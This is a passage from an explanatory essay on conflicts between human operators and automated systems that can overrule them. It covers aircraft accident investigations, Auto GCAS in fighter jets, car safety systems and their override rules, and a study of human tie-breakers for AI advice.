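In the experiment by Gutzeit and colleagues, people felt far more in control of the shapes that changed only after a keypress, but when they were free to press any key, they chose those shapes only 54% of the time. Nothing depended on the choice, so people might make more effort to keep control of a car. Still, even when people feel much more in control with one option, they won't necessarily give up much to keep that control.

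People may also tolerate less insistence in practice than they say they want. A driver who tells an interviewer that the car should be firm about safety may switch off the system after it has wrongly refused a lane change twice. Neither the smart-home questionnaire nor Shan's interviews could detect this. In a better test, people would use an insisting car and a yielding one for several weeks, and researchers would record how often they override each one, how often they switch it off, and which one they keep.

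## Accident investigations: insisting on the wrong decision and ignoring the right one

Flight recorders store what pilots and machines did, often second by second, and investigators have used them to reconstruct several conflicts between the two in detail. At Nagoya and Überlingen, either of the competing decisions would have been safe if everyone had followed it. In the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, only the pilots' decision was right.

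### Nagoya, 1994

Two surfaces at the tail of an airliner raise and lower its nose. The pilot moves the elevator, a hinged flap, by pushing or pulling the control column. The stabiliser is the larger surface in front of the elevator, and tilting it ("trimming") saves the pilot from holding a constant force on the column. On the Airbus A300 of China Airlines flight 140, the stabiliser had about three times the elevator's area, so when tilted to its limit, it could overpower the elevator.

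The first officer was landing the aircraft by hand on the evening of 26 April 1994. According to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), the official Japanese account, at about 1,070 feet he accidentally triggered go-around mode, which makes the aircraft abandon the landing and climb away. Thrust increased and the aircraft levelled off. Thirteen seconds after he triggered the mode, the crew engaged both autopilots, which began trying to make the aircraft climb. The cockpit recording does not explain why the crew engaged them.

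The crew still wanted to land. The captain told the first officer to disengage go-around mode and return to the normal approach path, and warned him twice that the mode was still active. So they knew about the mode, but not how the autopilot would respond when the first officer pushed against it. *Airbus 300B4-622R*, a case study by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains that pushing the control column with more than 15 kilograms of force normally disconnected the autopilot, but in landing and go-around modes no amount of force did. The push lowered the elevator, and the autopilot tilted the stabiliser the other way to keep the aircraft climbing.

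The autopilot's only information about what the crew wanted was the mode they had selected. The crew couldn't correct that selection by pressing the landing mode button, because landing mode was the only mode that did not cancel go-around mode.

Within 18 seconds, the stabiliser had moved from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees nose-up, close to its limit. The cockpit was dark, and the stabiliser indicators were on the console between the pilots, out of view when they looked ahead. The warning sound for stabiliser movement did not work while the autopilot was flying, and neither did the electric trim switch, which the first officer tried.

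The autopilots were on for only about 30 seconds, but the stabiliser stayed where they had left it. As the aircraft slowed, a separate system for preventing stalls added thrust, which raised the nose further. The captain took over at about 510 feet, found that he couldn't get the nose down, and decided to climb away after all. The extra thrust raised the nose to about 53 degrees, and the aircraft stalled. It crashed 100 seconds after the first officer's slip and almost a minute after the autopilots had disconnected, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

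Either landing or climbing away would have been safe. The aircraft crashed because its elevator was set for one and its stabiliser for the other.

The FAA lists three earlier conflicts between crew and autopilot, in 1985, 1989 and 1991, and the crews recovered from all of them. In the 1991 case, near Moscow, an Airbus A310 pitched up to about 88 degrees and went through four cycles of steep climbs and dives before the crew regained control. In June 1993, before the Nagoya accident, Airbus offered airlines a modification that made the autopilot disconnect under a force of 15 kilograms in go-around mode above 400 feet. Airbus only "recommended" the change, and China Airlines put it off until the computers needed repair. The struggle at Nagoya happened well above 400 feet, so the modification would probably have ended it early, provided the first officer pushed hard enough.

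After the accident, French and American regulators made the modification compulsory. In a letter to the FAA, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 1994) also proposed that the autopilot should disconnect under a set force at any altitude and in any mode, and that pilots should get a clear alert whenever the stabiliser moved.

Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission listed twelve causes. Five concern the aircraft's design, the missing modification or its optional status, and the Commission attributed two more partly to the design or the manual. The FAA nonetheless describes the investigation as focusing mainly on crew error. The Commission also concluded that training can prepare crews only up to a point, because people think less well under stress, and asked for a review of the automation with this in mind.

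### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Tupolev 154 with 69 people on board were flying on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Lake Constance. Both had TCAS, a system that tracks nearby aircraft and advises one crew to climb and the other to descend if a collision threatens. TCAS can't move the controls, so the pilots decide whether to follow its advice.

The air traffic controller in Zurich wanted the Tupolev to descend below the Boeing. He was working alone at two workstations, with part of his warning system and his main telephone lines out of service, and he noticed the danger late. He didn't know what TCAS was advising, because the system had no active link to the ground. TCAS had no information about his instructions. The Tupolev's crew received both commands, but apparently did not consider that TCAS would be giving the Boeing's crew the opposite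 advice.

The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's accident investigation bureau, gives the sequence:

| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | The controller begins an instruction to descend | |
| 36 | TCAS advises a climb as the crew begins to descend | TCAS advises a descent, and the crew follows |
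| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction | |
| 22 | | TCAS advises a faster descent |
| 13 | | The crew reports the descent, but the controller doesn't hear |
| 8 | TCAS advises a faster climb | |

In the Tupolev's cockpit, a copilot with no official role on the flight pointed out that TCAS was advising a climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot asked, "Descend?", and then the controller's second instruction interrupted them. The controller also told them the other aircraft was on their right, when it was on their left. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

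The Boeing and the Tupolev collided at 34,890 feet, about 1,100 feet below their original altitude. The controller's instruction, though late, would therefore have prevented the collision if the Boeing had stayed level, and the TCAS advice would very probably have prevented it if the Tupolev had climbed. The BFU judged that the Boeing's crew reacted correctly, but following TCAS protected them only if the Tupolev's crew followed it too.

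TCAS could also have reversed its advice when the Tupolev didn't climb, but only if the two aircraft had been more than 100 feet apart in height in the new direction. They were descending almost level with each other, so TCAS went on advising the Tupolev to climb long after its crew had committed to descending. The designers had set conditions like this because frequent reversals would make pilots trust the system less.

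The rules didn't settle whether the controller's command or the TCAS command took priority. The Tupolev's operations manual described the controller's instructions as a main means of avoiding collisions and TCAS as an additional aid, but it also prohibited manoeuvres against TCAS advice. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets worldwide standards, left pilots free to use their "best judgement and full authority". The BFU considered the instructor's decision understandable from his point of view but objected to the freedom the rules gave him, because a pilot has "no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give".

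The BFU recommended requiring pilots to follow TCAS even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. It also asked for TCAS advice to be sent automatically to controllers. According to *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* on Code7700, a website for pilots, ICAO now agrees that TCAS has priority.

This is a good argument for giving a machine's decision priority over a person's. TCAS compares the positions of both aircraft every second and coordinates its advice between them, whereas a controller's instruction takes several seconds to say and may reach only one crew. The pilots still fly the aircraft, though, and can refuse the advice if the manoeuvre would be dangerous.

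### The 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

The Boeing 737 MAX had engines that were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS to compensate. If a sensor showed that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS tilted the stabiliser to push the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

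On 29 October 2018, the pilots of Lion Air flight 610 were trying to climb away from Jakarta. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its final report (2019) that the left sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS therefore responded to a danger that didn't exist, and it couldn't detect the error because it never compared the two sensors. The pilots could tell that the nose was going down when it shouldn't, but they were also dealing with false warnings caused by the same sensor. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

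The captain used the trim switches to raise the nose more than 20 times. Each time this stopped MCAS, but it could start again five seconds after he released the switches. Pulling back on the column, which stopped automatic nose-down trim on earlier 737s, didn't stop MCAS. The captain then handed control to the first officer, who made shorter corrections, and the aircraft dived into the sea. All 189 people on board died.

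Another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the evening before. They switched off the electric trim, adjusted the stabiliser by hand and reached Jakarta safely. They didn't record this in the aircraft's log, so the next crew couldn't learn from it.

After the accident, the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots to use those cutout switches. The pilots of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 used them on 10 March 2019. Ethiopian investigators reported in a preliminary report (2019) that the left sensor had jumped to about 75 degrees soon after takeoff, while the right one showed about 15. The switches stopped MCAS, but the stabiliser was already tilted nose-down, and the crew couldn't move it by hand because the aircraft was flying so fast. They apparently switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

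Regulators around the world then grounded the 737 MAX. When the FAA allowed the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, it required MCAS to compare both sensors and do nothing if they disagreed. MCAS can still act against a pilot's input, but only once each time the measured angle becomes too high, and it may never tilt the stabiliser so far that the pilots can't control the aircraft with the column.

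### Drawing a conflict as a Petri net

*What the heck is it doing?* (Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais) proposes a method to help designers find such conflicts before anyone flies the aircraft. It represents the person and the machine as two linked *Petri nets*. A Petri net is a diagram of circles and bars. Each circle represents a possible state, such as "autopilot on", and a token in the circle shows that the state is current. Each bar represents a change of state, which can happen only if every circle leading into the bar holds a token. The change then moves the tokens on to the next circles. Some bars also need an outside event, such as a message from the other net.

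One of their cases is a July 2011 test flight of a helicopter drone belonging to the aerospace lab ONERA. The drone was to fly to point alpha (phase 1), then beta (phase 2), then gamma (phase 3). The machine's net has a circle for each phase. The human net has the same three circles, which represent the procedure the operators are following, plus circles for automatic and emergency manual control.

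Normally, reaching alpha moves the machine's token to phase 2 and sends a message to the operators' display. The message also moves the human token to phase 2, but only if the human net's "automatic" circle contains a token.

On the day, it began to rain during phase 1, and a safety pilot took manual control. This moved a token from "automatic" to "emergency manual". While trying to land, the pilot happened to fly over alpha. The software registered that phase 1 was complete, moved on to phase 2 and sent its message. The message had no effect because the human net's "automatic" circle was empty. Then the rain stopped and the pilot switched back to automatic control.

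The drone headed for beta, while the team expected it to resume its flight to alpha. Nobody understood what it was doing, and the operators began to panic. In the diagram, the human token is stuck in phase 1 because the message that would move it has already passed. Pizziol and colleagues call this a deadlock, although only the human half of the net is stuck.

A computer needs no information about what the states mean to search for changes that have become impossible. To search for mismatches instead, such as a machine in phase 2 and a person in phase 1, someone would have to list every combination of states that counts as a mismatch, which is hardly possible in a large system.

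The other case is an MD-88 airliner that climbed past the altitude its pilot had chosen. The autopilot had begun to level off, which switched off the function that detected the target altitude. The pilot then selected a different climb mode, which cancelled the levelling-off, so neither function was active when the aircraft reached the target. The pilot said, "Oops, it didn't arm," but the altitude function had armed, and the pilot's own mode change had undone its effect.

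Pizziol and colleagues trace such conflicts to changes that one side makes and the other can't see. They suggest either allowing only changes that both sides make together or informing each side of the other's changes. Informing a person is less certain to work because people miss messages. Most of the robot operators did so in the low-battery experiment by Dehais and colleagues. Tessier and Dehais (2012) report in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems* that when the researchers repeated the test with a message that briefly replaced the camera picture, nine of eleven operators let the robot return at once.

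A search for deadlocks would miss the struggle over the 737 MAX, though, because the pilot can keep trimming up and MCAS can keep trimming down, so neither gets stuck. Another of Tessier and Dehais's nets would detect it by recording how strong a claim each side has on a shared control. The weakest claim lets a side use the control only when it is free, a stronger one lets it take the control from the other side, and the strongest lets it take the control and keep it. If each side can take the control from the other, it can pass back and forth indefinitely, and Tessier and Dehais treat this state as inefficient or even dangerous.

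Either net can represent only the states that the modeller lists. Much of the danger at Nagoya came from the stabiliser's angle, which would appear in a net only if the modeller had thought to include a state such as "stabiliser near its limit". The two cases that Pizziol and colleagues analyse had also already happened, so they show that the method can describe a known conflict but not yet that it can find an unknown one.

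### Why the crews couldn't end the contest

The crews at Nagoya and in the 737 MAX did what normally makes the machine give way, but the designers had made an exception. Pushing the column disconnected the A300's autopilot except in landing and go-around modes, and pulling it stopped the 737's automatic trim except when MCAS was active. The designers had reasons for these exceptions. MCAS, for instance, was meant to help while a pilot was pulling the nose up, so it had to keep working then. But a person who pushes or pulls harder against an unexpected force is acting out of habit, and is unlikely to remember which modes are exceptions.

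Knowing the autopilot's mode isn't enough either. The captain at Nagoya named it twice, but the crew needed to know what the autopilot was doing to the stabiliser, just as the Tupolev's crew needed to know that the Boeing was descending.

The machines also kept insisting without treating people's resistance as evidence of a mistake. For MCAS, that evidence would have mounted quickly. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a high reading is false, and that pilots always correct MCAS when the reading is false but only one time in ten when it is true. After one correction, the chance that the reading is false is 9%. After two it is 50%, and after three it is 91%. Repeated corrections by the same pilot aren't fully independent, so the real probability would rise more slowly, but more than 20 corrections should have been enough. Comparing the two sensors would have revealed their disagreement without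 any corrections.

At Überlingen, TCAS was right to persist, while the controller repeated an instruction without new information. His second call seems to have settled the argument in the cockpit, although he still didn't know what TCAS was advising and repeating the instruction made it no more likely to be correct.

Switching the machine off did not always end the danger. At Nagoya the autopilots were off, and on the Ethiopian flight the cutout switches had stopped MCAS, but in both cases the stabiliser stayed where the machine had put it. An off switch protects people only if they can still control the aircraft in the state the machine leaves it. Designers can ensure this by limiting how much the machine can change while a person is resisting it, as the FAA eventually required for MCAS.

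### Accidents give no rate

Investigators study these flights because they went wrong, so we can't use their reports to estimate how often conflicts between pilots and machines end badly. In the FAA's account of Nagoya, three of the four conflicts ended in recovery, but we can't treat that as a general rate because a regulator's list may omit conflicts that a crew settles within seconds. To estimate the rate, we would need to know how many times machines acted against pilots across all flights, and how many of those times the machines were right.

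An accident can prove that a particular failure is possible, and a single case may justify removing its cause. But it can't show that machines should insist less in general, because flights on which an automatic system overruled a mistaken pilot and prevented a crash don't lead to accident investigations.

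## Safety records of aircraft and cars that can overrule their operators

For a few systems that can act without the operator or overrule them, either air forces count the crashes prevented or researchers compare vehicles with and without the system. One of these systems takes control of fighter jets from their pilots for a few seconds at a time.

### Pulling up at the last moment

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they faint in a tight turn, lose track of which way is up, or fixate on a target. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Lockheed Martin, the US Air Force and NASA developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to prevent them.

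The system predicts the aircraft's path from its position and altitude and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. It also accounts for how sharply the aircraft can climb. If a crash is imminent and the pilot does nothing, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and then returns control to the pilot.

In *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro describes a student who blacked out in an F-16 during a turn of more than 8 g. The jet fell from over three miles to under 4,400 feet within seconds, while the instructor shouted "recover" over the radio from another aircraft. With less than four seconds left, the jet righted itself and climbed.

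Earlier systems only warned the pilot. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) gives three reasons why warnings weren't enough: they were prone to false alarms, pilots might misread them or respond with the wrong manoeuvre, and an unconscious pilot can't respond at all.

The system waits because fighter pilots often dive towards the ground on purpose. Suppose that in one dive out of 1,000 the pilot won't pull up in time. Ten seconds before the last chance to recover, nearly all the other pilots are still diving too, so the chance that a diving pilot needs help is about 0.1%. If only one in 10,000 of those other pilots is still diving just before the last chance, the chance rises to about 91%. Waiting therefore gives the computer much better grounds for overruling the pilot, without any new sensor.

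To find out how long the system should wait before acting, the engineers had test pilots fly towards terrain and pull up when they reached the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. The system has to act after an automatic recovery stops being a nuisance but while the sharpest possible climb would still clear the ground. Lyons and colleagues call this interval the *nuisance budget*.

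Earlier efforts had used height above the ground instead. But an aircraft at 2,000 feet that is losing 100 feet a second will hit the ground in 20 seconds, while one losing 1,000 feet a second will hit it in two. A system triggered at a fixed height would act far too early for the first aircraft or too late for the second.

### Why preventing crashes came third

The designers ranked three requirements. First, the system must do no harm, which means it must not put the aircraft out of control or exceed what the aircraft or pilot can withstand. Second, it must not interfere with low flying, weapons, air combat or close formation. Third, it must prevent collisions.

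This order may seem odd for a safety system, but pilots can switch the system off. If it could prevent 98% of ground crashes but annoyed pilots so much that it was off on 30% of flights, it would prevent only about 69% of them. One that could prevent 90% and was off on 5% of flights would prevent about 86%. (The 98% is the share of past accidents that the designers aimed to prevent. The other figures are invented.)

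Pilots can also override the system while it is acting, which protects a conscious pilot if the stored map or the navigation is wrong. A pilot who wakes up during the climb can join in the recovery. Lockheed Martin describes a student who did this and pulled harder than the computer.

In tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure. If test conditions were like those in service, the true failure rate is probably below 0.2%. However, the test flights may not have included the faulty sensors and unusual manoeuvres that occur over years of use.

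### Counting the crashes that didn't happen

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's web page counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Tal Galaor, the head of the company's Israeli division, put the total at 12 aircraft and at least 13 pilots in December 2026, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) ("Israeli F-16s to get American ground-collision avoidance system"). The company's figures may be out of date, since its web page gives them beside plans for 2019 and 2020.

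To count an incident as a save, someone has to judge what would have happened without the computer. When the student's jet pulled up, even the instructor couldn't tell whether the student or the computer had done it until they watched the cockpit recording. A recording makes the case of an unconscious pilot clear enough, but when a conscious pilot was half a second late, nobody can be sure the jet would have crashed.

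Shapiro reports that in 2016, before most of these saves, the Air Force expected the system to save 10 lives and at least 14 aircraft over the remaining service life of its F-16s, based on past accident rates. The recorded saves are roughly similar in number, so they are unlikely to be mostly false. But the number of pilots recorded as saved is already above the forecast, and many F-16s are still flying. The forecast may have been too low, or some of those pilots may have been able to recover without the system.

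Neither count of saves includes unnecessary recoveries, so we can't tell how many the Air Force accepts for each pilot saved. The counts also leave out ground crashes that the system failed to prevent. Comparing ground crashes per flying hour before and after installation would include those failures, but changes in training and missions would also affect the result.

The Air Force had already halted the programme once, in the 1990s, based on an analysis of accident data. When Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the analysis in 2003, he found that it left out flying hours and so could not give accident rates. He obtained the hours and concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical failure. The Air Force then approved the system.

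More aircraft are getting Auto GCAS. The F-35 received it in 2019. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* (2026) reports that the Navy will fit it to two types of carrier aircraft, and NEWSru.co.il reports that Israel will soon install it in its F-16s.

### From resistance to trust

*Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides from the Australian Society of Air Safety Investigators (ASASI), describes "fierce resistance from the pilot community" to the system initially, despite the lives at stake. It credits pilots' later trust to extensive interviews and surveys of pilots, repeated redesign, and features that made the system's behaviour visible.

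Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots who had flown with the system. The pilots cared most that it didn't intervene when they didn't need it. They also valued its reliability and its use of the same wings-level pull they had learned in training. Two arrows on the head-up display move towards each other as the aircraft nears the point of recovery, and the pilots said these helped them anticipate what the system would do.

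This fits the experiment by Dehais and colleagues, in which robot operators fought a machine because they had missed the reason for its behaviour. The arrows appear where the pilot is already looking and before the machine acts. But the test pilots were recalling their earlier doubts, and they had seen far more of the system's testing than an ordinary pilot would. Niedober, Cacanindin and colleagues (2014), who studied the engineers' side of the project, attribute part of its success to the engineers and test pilots thinking alike, which a carmaker can't count on with millions of customers it doesn't know.

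The arrows could also do harm. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots might use them to see how much lower they can go, or fly more aggressively because they expect the system to rescue them. Some of the recorded saves would then be from dangers the system had helped create. The designers assumed that pilots would keep flying as they had before.

### Correcting a skid

Electronic stability control has the longest record of any car system that acts without the driver's approval. It compares where the driver is steering with how the car is turning. If the car starts to skid, the system brakes individual wheels, which a driver with one brake pedal can't do, and may reduce engine power.

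The system usually doesn't conflict with the driver's decisions, because it helps the car go where the driver is pointing it. It can conflict with them in deep snow, where the driver wants the wheels to spin and the system cuts the power. Many cars therefore have a button that switches the system off.

Charles Farmer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, estimated in 2010 that stability control reduced a vehicle's risk of a fatal single-vehicle crash by about half. He compared vehicles that had stability control as standard with earlier versions of the same models that didn't. This removes many differences between cars, but the vehicles with stability control were also newer, and their drivers may have differed. A new comparison is difficult because the United States has required stability control on new cars since the 2012 model year, so few recent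 cars lack it.

### How much automatic braking prevents

Automatic emergency braking detects an imminent collision, warns the driver, and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. The largest recent study of it comes from PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports from 16 states. It estimated how much each system reduced the type of crash it is meant to prevent:

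| System | All crashes | Moderate or worse injury | Serious or fatal injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking, rear-end crashes | 49% | 55% | 42% |
| Emergency braking for pedestrians and cyclists | 9% (injury crashes only) | 8% | 10% |
| Lane-departure warning only | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Warning and lane keeping | 5% | 9% | No clear effect |
| Warning, lane keeping and lane centring | 4% | 11% | 12% |

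The estimate in the first row, for all rear-end crashes, is by far the most certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.5% to 49.7%. The interval for serious or fatal crashes with pedestrians and cyclists is much wider, from 1.5% to 17.8%. PARTS couldn't produce a stable estimate for fatal crashes alone. PARTS suggests that braking prevents fewer of the worst rear-end crashes because these often involve high speeds or impaired drivers.

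The lane results seem to support Inagaki and Sheridan's argument that acting prevents more accidents than warning, because only the systems that also steer had a clear effect. But the intervals for warning alone and for the steering systems overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. Drivers also use lane-keeping systems less than the others, so the results would understate how effective the steering is when switched on.

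The 49% doesn't measure the effect of overruling drivers either. Every car in the study with automatic braking also had a collision warning, and some drivers presumably heard it and braked in time themselves.

PARTS didn't know how far each car had travelled, so it used *quasi-induced exposure*. It compared how often cars hit the vehicle in front with how often they were hit from behind. How often a car is hit from behind should depend on how much it is on the road, not on whether it has automatic braking. If cars without the system hit the vehicle in front 80 times for every 100 times they are hit from behind, and cars with it do so 40 times, the estimated reduction in crashes into the vehicle in front is 50%.

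This method can overstate the benefit of a machine that sometimes brakes by mistake. A car that brakes for no reason is more likely to be hit from behind, and the method counts those extra crashes as a sign that the car is driven more. Suppose automatic braking prevents 45% of the crashes in which a car hits the one ahead, but makes the car 10% more likely to be hit from behind. The method would then give an estimate of 50% instead of 45%, because the extra crashes count in the system's favor.

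The flaw can't explain the whole result. If automatic braking prevented no crashes, cars with it would have to be hit almost twice as often as cars without it to produce a 49% reduction, and PARTS cites research using actual mileage that supports the comparison. But the study can't show how often the brakes come on by mistake or how many crashes this causes, and police reports omit false activations that don't end in a crash.

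Newer cars have fewer crashes in general, and nearly all of them have automatic braking, so the effect of other improvements can be mistaken for an effect of the braking. PARTS therefore adjusted its estimates for cars from model year 2020 onwards. Even so, PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) found that the reduction in rear-end crashes rose from 46% in the oldest group of cars to 52% in the newest. Both PARTS studies recorded whether a car left the factory with a system, but not whether the system was on at the time of the crash. If some drivers had switched it off, the braking is more effective when it is on than these figures suggest.

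### When the driver may interrupt the brakes

UN Regulation 152, in force since January 2020, sets the rules for emergency braking in cars and vans in the many countries that apply it. The text published by the UNECE, the UN's economic commission for Europe, lets the driver override the system at any time "through a conscious action", such as steering or pressing the accelerator to the floor. An amendment that took effect in September 2021 improved the test for false reactions (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R152*, 2020). France submitted a further paper on false activation and driver intervention in September 2025.

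Regulation 131 gives drivers of trucks and buses the same right. Under its 2014 text, on the EU's legal website EUR-Lex, false warnings and false braking should also not be so common that they encourage drivers to switch the system off. The designers of Auto GCAS had the same concern when they gave avoiding interference with the pilot priority over preventing collisions.

An earlier EU rule for heavy vehicles accepted as an override any positive action that showed the driver was aware of the emergency, even using the indicator. This makes sense because the machine acts when the driver seems unaware of the danger. But an action can be a poor sign of awareness. A driver who stamps on the accelerator while meaning to brake gives the car the same input as one who deliberately overrides it. In Inagaki's car park example, where blocking the accelerator seemed justified, this kind of override could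 therefore cancel the braking.

The EU's General Safety Regulation of 2019, which has required emergency braking on all new cars since July 2024, lets drivers interrupt a single braking manoeuvre or switch the system off. Switching it off takes a sequence of actions, and it comes back on when the driver next starts the car. In some cars, switching off stability control also disables emergency braking, so a driver who does this to get out of snow could lose both. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2026) describes a proposal to require at least two deliberate actions in such cases.

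The United States has moved more slowly. A rule issued in 2024 would require more capable automatic braking on new cars from September 2029, but in November 2026 NHTSA proposed to delay this until September 2031. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes the agency's administrator as saying the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". Most new American cars already have some form of automatic braking. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 carmakers have completed a voluntary commitment to fit it to nearly all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds. The delay therefore mainly affects how well the brakes must work.

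### Why a car may not enforce the speed limit

The same EU law has required *intelligent speed assistance* on all new cars since July 2024. The car reads the speed limit from road signs, a map or both. If the driver exceeds it, the car may sound a warning, vibrate, push back through the accelerator pedal or gently slow down. The law requires the system to let drivers exceed the limit it has detected. Drivers can also switch it off, though it comes back on the next time the car starts.

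According to the law's preamble, an off switch is necessary because bad weather, roadworks, and missing or misleading signs can cause false warnings. A car would be dangerous if it mistook a 30 km/h sign on a side road for the motorway's limit and enforced it.

The EU's choice to give the driver the last word conflicts with the rule of Slavkovik and colleagues that users may not overrule a refusal that protects bystanders, since speeding endangers other people. The choice seems right as long as the machine's information is this unreliable, because a car that wrongly insisted would endanger bystanders too. The case for an override would be weaker if cars always had the correct limit, although a driver might still need to accelerate out of danger.

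### Why these machines can insist

The four systems differ in ways that affect how likely the operator is to be wrong and how much each mistake would cost:

| System | Time for the operator to act | What the machine relies on | Harm from a false intervention | How the operator can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground collision avoidance | A few seconds, perhaps while unconscious | Position, altitude and stored terrain | A sudden climb during an attack or in formation | Override it, or switch it off beforehand |
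| Stability control | A fraction of a second | Steering angle and the car's movement | Loss of power when the driver needs it | In many cars, switch it off beforehand |
| Emergency braking | Usually a second or two | Cameras or radar | A rear-end crash | Steer or floor the accelerator |
| Speed assistance | Often minutes | Road signs and maps | Driving too slowly for the traffic | Press the accelerator, or switch it off |

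The first three insist only briefly, acting when the operator has almost no time left and stopping once the danger has passed. The software of the 737 MAX, by contrast, could keep pushing the nose down. Speed assistance can conflict with the driver's choice of speed for a whole journey, but the driver has time to check the signs and traffic, so there is much less reason to let the car decide.

These systems also work in a narrow domain where the machine hardly needs to guess what the operator wants. No pilot wants to hit the ground, and few drivers want to skid or hit the car ahead. By contrast, someone who is speeding may know the limit and prefer to arrive earlier, so the driver's disagreement with the machine is partly about preferences.

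A choice of route is more like the speeding case. Designers could decide when Auto GCAS should intervene by studying pilots who flew at a mountain and pulled up, because there is a moment after which every competent pilot would have done so. There is no such moment when a driver wants to go straight on and the car's route goes left. Waiting until the junction won't help the car distinguish a driver who has missed something from one who just prefers that road.

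## AI advisers and language-model assistants that disagree with their users

Many AI systems that disagree with people can only advise them. A program that examines skin photographs, for example, gives the dermatologist an opinion. Like the driver of the human-led car in Rothfuß's simulator, the dermatologist makes the final decision and has to judge when the program's opinion is better than their own.

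### A second person to settle disagreements

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary AI advice with a procedure they call the *hybrid confirmation tree*. A person and an AI judge the same case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer stands. If not, a second person decides the case, also without the AI's influence.

The comparison used ten datasets with more than 41,000 yes-or-no judgements by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, detecting deepfakes and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. The tie-breaking procedure was more accurate than ordinary advice in all ten datasets. The gain ranged from 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and was about 4.5 points overall. However, the researchers only simulated the procedure, by trying every possible pair of people who had judged without AI. A real tie-breaker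 might know that a case was disputed and judge it differently.

The person and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases:

| | Share of all cases | Advised person ends up right | Tie-breaker is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| They disagree and the AI is right | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| They disagree and the AI is wrong | 13% | 80% | 47% |

People advised by an AI mostly kept their own answer, whether or not the AI was right. In 100 cases with these averages, they would settle about 17.5 of the 34 disagreements correctly, while a tie-breaker would settle about 21 correctly.

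Berger and colleagues separate two reasons for this, using signal detection theory. People accepted 34% of correct advice that contradicted them and 20% of incorrect advice. Their ability to tell the two apart is

*d*′ = *z*(0.34) − *z*(0.20) ≈ 0.43

where *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Someone who couldn't tell good advice from bad would score 0, and someone who accepted 84% of the good and 16% of the bad would score about 2. People were also reluctant to accept any advice, although the AI was right more often than they were in most disagreements.

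Explanations from the AI didn't reliably help. The tie-breaking procedure was still more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons with an AI that explained its judgement. It was less accurate in three, all from a study of fake hotel reviews in which unaided people were right only 51% of the time, so a human tie-breaker was doing little more than guessing.

The table also shows that always following the AI would have settled 21 of the 34 disagreements correctly, the same number as the tie-breaker. These are rounded averages, and the result differs between datasets, but they suggest that the procedure's main advantage is over a person who takes advice, not over the AI alone.

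In theory it should beat both. If people are right with probability *p* and the AI with probability *q*, and their errors are independent, the procedure's accuracy is

*pq* + *p*²(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*qp*

With *p* = 0.7 and *q* = 0.8, the formula gives 83%. But it assumes that the tie-breaker is equally likely to be right whether or not the AI is. In fact, the tie-breaker was right 71% of the time when the AI was right and 47% of the time when it was wrong, because cases that mislead the AI tend to mislead people as well. In about 10% of cases, the first person made the same mistake as the AI, so nobody checked it.

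The procedure needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. A hospital could arrange that for mammograms, but a driver with nine seconds before a junction couldn't. People did slightly worse with a weak tie-breaker than with ordinary advice, while a strong one improved their results by 6 to 17 points. Berger and colleagues suggest using senior doctors to break ties for junior ones.

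This is an alternative to both insisting and yielding, because the machine's judgement counts but prevails only if a person agrees with it. However, the first person no longer makes the final decision, since a colleague and the AI can outvote them. Berger and colleagues say the procedure maintains human agency. That is true of people as a group, but an outvoted doctor may not feel in control.

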